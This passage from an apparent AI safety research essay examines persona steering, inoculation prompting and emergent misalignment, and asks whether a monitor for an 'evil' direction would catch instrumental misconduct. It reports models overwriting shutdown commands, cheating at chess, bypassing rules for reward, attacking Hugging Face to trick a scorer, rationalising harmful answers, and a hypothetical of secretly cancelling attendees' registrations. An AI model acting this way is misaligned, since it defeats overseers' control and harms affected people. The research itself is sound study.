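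The sign of the intervention only partly explains the results, because how researchers remove the direction also matters. If they subtract a fixed amount, training can adjust the weights to compensate, whereas ablation removes however much the weights produce. This may be why ablation throughout training reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the different outcomes to the training data, but the two experiments also differ in model size, training method and intervention, so comparing them can't establish which difference matters.

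They also report that adding the persona direction while training on insecure code didn't produce broad misalignment. They take this to mean that such misalignment is more than movement along a direction. But we would expect the same result from preventative steering, because the weights don't need to learn a component that researchers already supply. The test is therefore weak evidence against a single axis. Adding the direction while training on bad medical advice would be more informative, because that training produces plenty of misalignment to prevent.

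#### Predicting a failure before trying to prevent it

A direction may be more reliable for predicting misalignment than for controlling it. Drake and Eberstadt measured how strongly the training loss changed when they moved each finished 32-billion-parameter model along the persona direction. The effect was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for sports advice, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. The misalignment rates rose in the same order, at 0.1%, 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%.

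This measure did better than judging how harmful the data looked, since the sports advice was the most explicitly harmful of the four. But a random ranking of four datasets would match the order one time in 24. Each dataset had only one training run per starting model, and Drake and Eberstadt call the screen tentative.

#### Side effects and alternatives

An intervention can also change behaviour outside the five dispositions. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied the method to sycophancy and hallucination in three open models. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the hallucination vector during training cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%. The intervention changed refusals much more than hallucination, its intended target, which stayed at 70% or above in all three models.

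Here the side effect was welcome, partly because training on hallucinations had weakened refusals. But when Tang and colleagues used the sycophancy vector in Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on the same benchmark, while unsafe answers fell on another. They ran each setting once and didn't test the evil vector, so its side effects could differ. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering also changes how often attempts to bypass safety training succeed, more so in larger models. Ablating the refusal component reduced the problem but didn't fully restore safety.

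Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt so that the unwanted behaviour seems acceptable in context, without intervening on a direction. Drake and Eberstadt presented insecure code as a requested security exercise, and the misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to zero. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but remained about as aligned as models that hadn't learned to. This suggests that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without taking on the broader character.

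Inoculation prompting has limits. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. Their own documents conveying a similar message also failed to protect the model. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could later trigger misalignment, even when they meant the opposite.

### Whether dangerous conduct needs a rogue character

A monitor for evil protects against dangerous conduct only if that conduct includes something it detects as evil. Instrumental power-seeking need not, because a model can gain access or resources just to finish its task, without wanting anyone to suffer.

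*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes agents that occasionally altered the board in their favour when playing chess against a much stronger program, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. It also describes models that were told to shut down while working through maths problems, some of which overwrote the shutdown command. These actions help to win a game or finish a list of problems, so they don't require a misaligned persona. They may not involve much concern for survival or power either, because a model could simply be persistent.

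A model can face the same temptation when working for a good cause. In one test scenario from *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a model is assigned to organise a climate conference and told that influential sceptics plan to attend. If the model secretly cancelled their registrations, it would be using its access to control people, but for a purpose that many users would support.

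Ordinary training can reward this kind of conduct. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gave models tasks they could complete while following all the rules, but rewarded them only for the work they finished. The models learned to bypass the rules, and did so on new tasks too. Emergent misalignment also spreads to new tasks, but here breaking the rules still helps with them, so a tendency to take useful shortcuts could explain the spread without a malicious persona.

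A real incident provides similar evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the inquiry by the evaluation group METR, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. This is evidence about their motive, not their activations, so an evil or power-seeking direction could still have been active during the attack.

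Models can also cause harm while reasoning as if they were following their rules. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models trained on a constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps, and about the same rate as the ordinary model by step 120. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example by describing a shiv as "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the model without constitution training. A model that rationalises breaking its rules may look quite different from one that openly rejects them, both in its reasoning and on a monitor for evil.

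#### Objections to the instrumental route

The instrumental argument is easier to defend for small acts of disobedience than for catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival can be useful for many goals, but that the claim that shutdown would be catastrophically difficult requires much stronger premises. For instance, an agent might value staying on but value following instructions more.

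*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds a similar gap between Turner and colleagues' theorem about avoiding shutdown and the claim that agents would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't argue for this at length. An agent trying to avoid shutdown would disempower humanity if it believed it had to, but the theorem doesn't show that agents would believe this. The gap matters less for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, because breaking into another company's systems is harmful even if the agents have no further aim.

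*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that some companies' models resist shutdown much more than others, and attributes this to specific training choices. This is another objection to the instrumental explanation, because we might expect more uniform behaviour if survival were useful for almost any task. But training also affects how persistently a model pursues its task and how much weight it gives to instructions, so the same instrumental reasoning could lead to different rates of resistance.

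The inoculation results are stronger evidence that character matters. Models that learn the same cheating become broadly misaligned only when the cheating seems forbidden. This is hard to explain in purely instrumental terms, because cheating earns the same reward in both cases. Forbidden cheating does, however, imply a different sort of character. The persona account therefore better explains how misalignment spreads to unrelated situations, although a model could seek power without such a persona.

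Researchers could test whether one monitor covers both routes by measuring an open model's activations along an evil direction when it plays chess honestly, when it cheats to win, and when it is told to play a malicious character who cheats. If the reading rises above the honest baseline only for the malicious character, an evil monitor would miss instrumental cheating. If it also rises when the model cheats just to win, the direction represents more than villainy, perhaps including the fact that the model is breaking the rules.
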